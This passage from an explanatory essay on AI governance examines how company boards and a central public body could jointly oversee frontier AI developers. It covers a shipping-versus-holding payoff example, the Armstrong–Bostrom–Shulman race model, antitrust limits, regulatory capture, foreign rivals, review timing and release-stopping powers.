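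The companies' potential profits also affect whether they would want a central body. The companies in the example would welcome an effective penalty, because it would raise their profits from 7 to 10. If both could earn 12 by shipping, they would prefer no rule and would probably lobby against one. The public might still want them to hold, because the profit figures don't include harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. An industry-run body is therefore most plausible for dangers that would hurt every developer's business.

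### What each tier can add

Only the central body can impose the same penalty on A and B. It can also notice dangers that build up across several companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting rules that make banks hold more capital when lending grows too fast. To estimate how much harm each developer's internal models could do, a government coordinator would multiply the models' training compute by scores for how independently they act and how many systems they can reach. If the total for the leading developers rose quickly, all of them would have to do more testing or accept tighter limits on how fast they deploy models.

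Mehta would also give less weight to tests by outsiders with limited access to a model. A thousand hours of testing through ordinary public access would count as 200, while the same hours with full access to the model's internals would count in full. These weights are placeholders, and nobody has tried the scheme. But a common rule would let companies slow down together during a surge, when a company whose board slowed it down alone would fall behind its rivals.

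Directors can question staff and see internal records long before an outsider knows what to ask for, but it is difficult to get them to pass on what they learn. Suppose that A's directors discover after a release that executives skipped the tests. The penalty for shipping untested is 12 and the chance of detection is 30 per cent, so the company can expect to lose 3.6 if it keeps quiet. If the central body would impose the full penalty of 12 even when the company confesses, a board loyal to the company will say nothing.

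A reduced penalty of 3.3 would make confession cheaper than silence. The central body can't reduce it much further, because below 3 a company whose rival holds could ship, confess and still earn more than by holding. The reduced penalty therefore has to fall between 3 and 3.6, a narrow range for a central body that can only guess at the companies' profits. If the chance of detection rises to 60 per cent, the expected cost of silence rises to 7.2, and the reduced penalty can be anything between 3 and 7.2. An extra penalty for hiding a known problem would also widen the range.

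The central body cannot rely on the boards alone to detect problems. If it did, a board that stayed silent would run almost no risk of being caught, and silence would always cost less than reporting. The central body needs some information that does not pass through the directors, from its own examiners, an auditor or employees. Peach Bottom's regulator, for example, learned from outside engineers that operators were sleeping on duty.

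### A published model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a similar problem in which any number of teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

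A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity (e) towards that rival. With an enmity of 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(e*n*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because each team has a smaller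 chance of winning and so less to lose from making its own system riskier.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also cover races in which each team knows only its own capability and races in which each team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
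| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. More teams can reduce the risk, however, if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Knowing more about capabilities often increases the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but it cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind.

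The model has no regulator, but its results suggest why one might help. In all three versions the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions. The teams therefore accept a risk of disaster that doesn't change the order in which they finish. A safety rule that applied to every team would leave that order unchanged, but a team that adopted the rule alone might lose.

Competition for profit also gives a central body some reason to keep what it learns about capabilities from rival companies. The body could still publish whether a company completed its tests, because that needn't reveal how capable the company's model is.

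These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, while real developers release many models and several can prosper at once. They also assume that a disaster wipes out everything the winning team values. A company that expected other people to bear most of the harm might take even greater risks.

### Duties to investors and competition law

One objection to relying on boards is that directors owe duties to investors. A board that holds alone costs its company 2 or 3 units in the example, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists fiduciary duties among the risks for companies that agree to slow down together. A common penalty largely answers the objection. Once the expected penalty for shipping exceeds 3 units, holding earns more for investors, so a board can hold and still serve them. This answer fails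 if the company is close to collapse, because a fine that would arrive after bankruptcy does not deter it from shipping.

Investors don't all have the same interests either. A pension fund with equal stakes in A and B would want both to hold, because the two companies together earn 20 if both hold, 18 if one ships and 14 if both ship. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the largest funds own shares in nearly every big company and could ask all of them about safety. But founders can outvote the funds at most developers.

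If the companies agreed among themselves to halt development, they might break competition law. According to an article in Lawfare, American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. The article describes a joint agreement to halt development as a hard case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might see such an agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing protection for joint research covers only part of the risk.

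Officials have shown little sympathy for an exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thinks current law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

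The law is clearest about sharing technical warnings. In a 2014 statement, the government told companies that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the talks did not appear to be about a general slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control and biological attacks, but it would not let A and B agree to hold their models.

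A public rule avoids most of the difficulty because A and B can each obey it without making an agreement with the other. An industry body that writes its own rules would be in a weaker legal position, so Thomas wants the law creating that body to include an exemption for safety coordination.

### Capture and foreign rivals

The companies might take control of the central body by supplying its tests, even without winning a vote. In her commentary on OpenAI's federal proposal, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that whoever defines how to measure AI self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. OpenAI proposes that the government develop these measures with the companies. Khan accepts that officials need the companies' expertise, but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body that makes the final decision about what the measures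 contain.

Thomas would choose governors for their judgement and their skill at "adversarial oversight", and thinks an activist investor might suit the job better than an eminent scientist. The industry body would have a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the agency above it could punish it for failing to do so or act against a company directly. This arrangement is a good defence against a lax industry body, though it depends on an agency that the president controls.

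Capture can also make rules too strict. An established developer may welcome an expensive test that it can afford and a newcomer can't. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller rival, objected to large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He has an obvious interest in the matter, but Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, whose audits and tests could impose costs on a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. Penalties that rise with revenue would help limit the disadvantage to smaller firms, as would letting the central body pay for some of the tests.

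Foreign developers are a harder problem. Suppose that A is American, B is foreign, and the American centre can fine only A. B ships. An expected penalty above 2 will still make A hold, but A then earns 5 while B earns 13. The rule therefore moves business from A to B, and the public may be no safer if B's model reaches the same users.

The central body can change this if B needs American customers. Thomas would bar cloud companies and other sellers in the United States from offering a foreign model that had not passed the same tests. Anyone can download and run an open model, so Thomas would require businesses that offer one to use a version from a public register. They would also have to swear, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. The government would pay to test the models on the register, so that businesses would not each have to test them.

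These rules would not stop a determined individual from using a forbidden model. Thomas expects them to work better for businesses, which account for most use. They also don't cover a model that B sells elsewhere or gives to its own army. In the long run, each country could test its own companies' models and accept the others' results, as Google has proposed. Rivals have accepted more surprising arrangements, such as the 1987 agreement, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites.

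### Boards that meet too rarely

Directors have other jobs, and a committee that meets once a quarter may find that the company has already released a model or used it to build the next one. More meetings would help a little, but directors can't supervise daily work and would probably do it badly if they tried.

Overseers can set conditions in advance and let someone on the spot apply them. Stock exchanges, for example, stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, without calling a board meeting. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer state what it must finish checking before it can begin the next important step. The developer would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. A growing gap between the two would be a sign that checking was falling behind. A developer builds up what they call "review debt" when it moves on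 to the next model with serious questions about the last one still open.

Neither the time spent building a model nor the time spent reviewing it proves that the model is safe, because the length of a review does not show how good it was. A company can also distort the figures by starting to count building time late or defining review narrowly. The useful part of the idea is the fixed condition, because directors can agree, when they are not under pressure to release, that no model goes out until the reviewers have explained every serious incident with the last one. The chief executive would then need the directors' consent to break the rule, so the directors would not have to find out about a release in time to object.

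### Could a public body inspect five companies itself?

If there are only about five frontier developers, a government could put inspectors in all of them. Khan uses this argument against relying on private auditors. Governments license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. With roughly five companies, government inspectors might be quicker to organise, and they might be harder to influence because no company would be paying them. They could also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

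One can take Khan's argument further and ask why boards should have any role in safety. With two tiers of oversight, each body can assume the other is watching, whereas a single public inspector would know the job was its own. The inspector's decisions would also apply to every company, unlike a board's.

However, oversight would take more work than one might expect from the number of companies, because each has many models, including some that only its own staff use. Khan concedes that a mixture of public and private assessors may make sense as that number grows. The government would also have to hire people whom the companies pay extremely well. Even if it had enough inspectors, they would need to act promptly on what they found, which Silicon Valley Bank's inspectors did not do.

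Inspectors also can't do a board's ordinary work. They can find that executives earn bonuses for early releases, but the directors set those bonuses. They can report that a chief executive ignores warnings, but the board has to replace him, since few people would want officials to choose the heads of private companies. A strong public inspector would make the board less important for technical checks, but the inspector would still need a board that could change how the company behaved between inspections.

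### Who appoints the safety directors

If a controlling founder chooses the safety committee, its members are likely to share his view of whether a release is worth the risk. A trust or foundation can choose more independent people, but few companies have one. The central body could appoint the members, as the Federal Reserve Board appoints three of each Reserve Bank's nine directors. But a president who controlled the central body could then influence several AI companies' boards at once. The old case for separate boards was partly that a governor could not easily influence several at once.

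A better compromise is to have the company nominate the committee's members and the central body approve them. The central body could refuse a candidate only on published grounds, such as business ties to the company or a lack of relevant experience. The company could remove a safety director during a fixed term only for a stated cause, and would have to send its reasons to the central body. The Federal Reserve Board's power to approve Reserve Bank presidents works similarly.

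The committee's members should receive cash instead of shares. With shares, they too would gain when the company ships early, and the central body would have approved directors whose incentives had not changed.

### Who receives the reports

Under the accord, each company's auditor reports to that company's own board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a single testing method. Six committees could therefore receive reassuring reports based on different tests, and nobody would be in a position to compare them.

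The auditor should send its report to the committee and the central body on the same day. Directors would then have little to gain from hiding a bad finding, because the central body would almost certainly learn of anything in the report. For problems that arise between audits, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fixed route with a time limit at each step. A concern goes first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent outside body. The time limits prevent a manager or a board from ending the matter by failing to reply.

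They would also pay inspectors from a fund to which every developer contributes, so that no company could threaten to stop its own inspector's pay. They argue that independence depends on who can dismiss the inspector as well as who pays. An inspector whom the chief executive can dismiss is not very independent, even if they report directly to the central body.

Staff may be less candid with an auditor if they know that the auditor's reports go directly to a regulator. The nuclear industry keeps its inspectors' grades private partly for this reason. The central body should therefore keep most reports confidential and treat a problem more leniently if the company reports it promptly.

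### Who may stop a release

The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals differ most over whether the government could block or reverse a model's release. OpenAI's would deny it that power. Khan writes that Anthropic's, published eight days later, would let the government use it when a model failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. She suggests that if the government's testers miss their deadline, the company should have to wait a little longer instead of getting automatic permission.

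Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outside supervisor a short, published list of things it could stop:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents act outside a closed test environment

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. The four authors would begin with a contract between the developers and the supervisor, which would take effect only when an agreed number of developers had signed. This deals with the problem in the example, because no company has to hold until its rivals have promised to do the same. A developer could still withdraw when a stop became expensive, so the authors expect that a law would eventually have to replace the contract. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions and may benefit from the record-keeping they recommend, but they have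 less obvious reason to favour an outside stop.

The power to stop an institution is of little use if nobody dares to use it. Switzerland's bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The rules should therefore require a supervisor to record and explain its important decisions not to act.

The simplest arrangement is to require both the board's committee and the central body to approve a release. This will delay some safe models, but fewer dangerous ones will get through. If the two tiers' mistakes are unrelated and each wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe models, 19 per cent will be delayed. If each misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, only 4 per cent will get past both.

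That second figure also depends on the two tiers' mistakes being unrelated. If both tiers rely on the same auditor's report, they will tend to miss the same models, and the combined figure could be close to 20 per cent. Mid Staffordshire had several approvals that mostly rested on the same few sources. The central body should therefore run some tests of its own, even if the auditor is competent and the company's committee has already approved.
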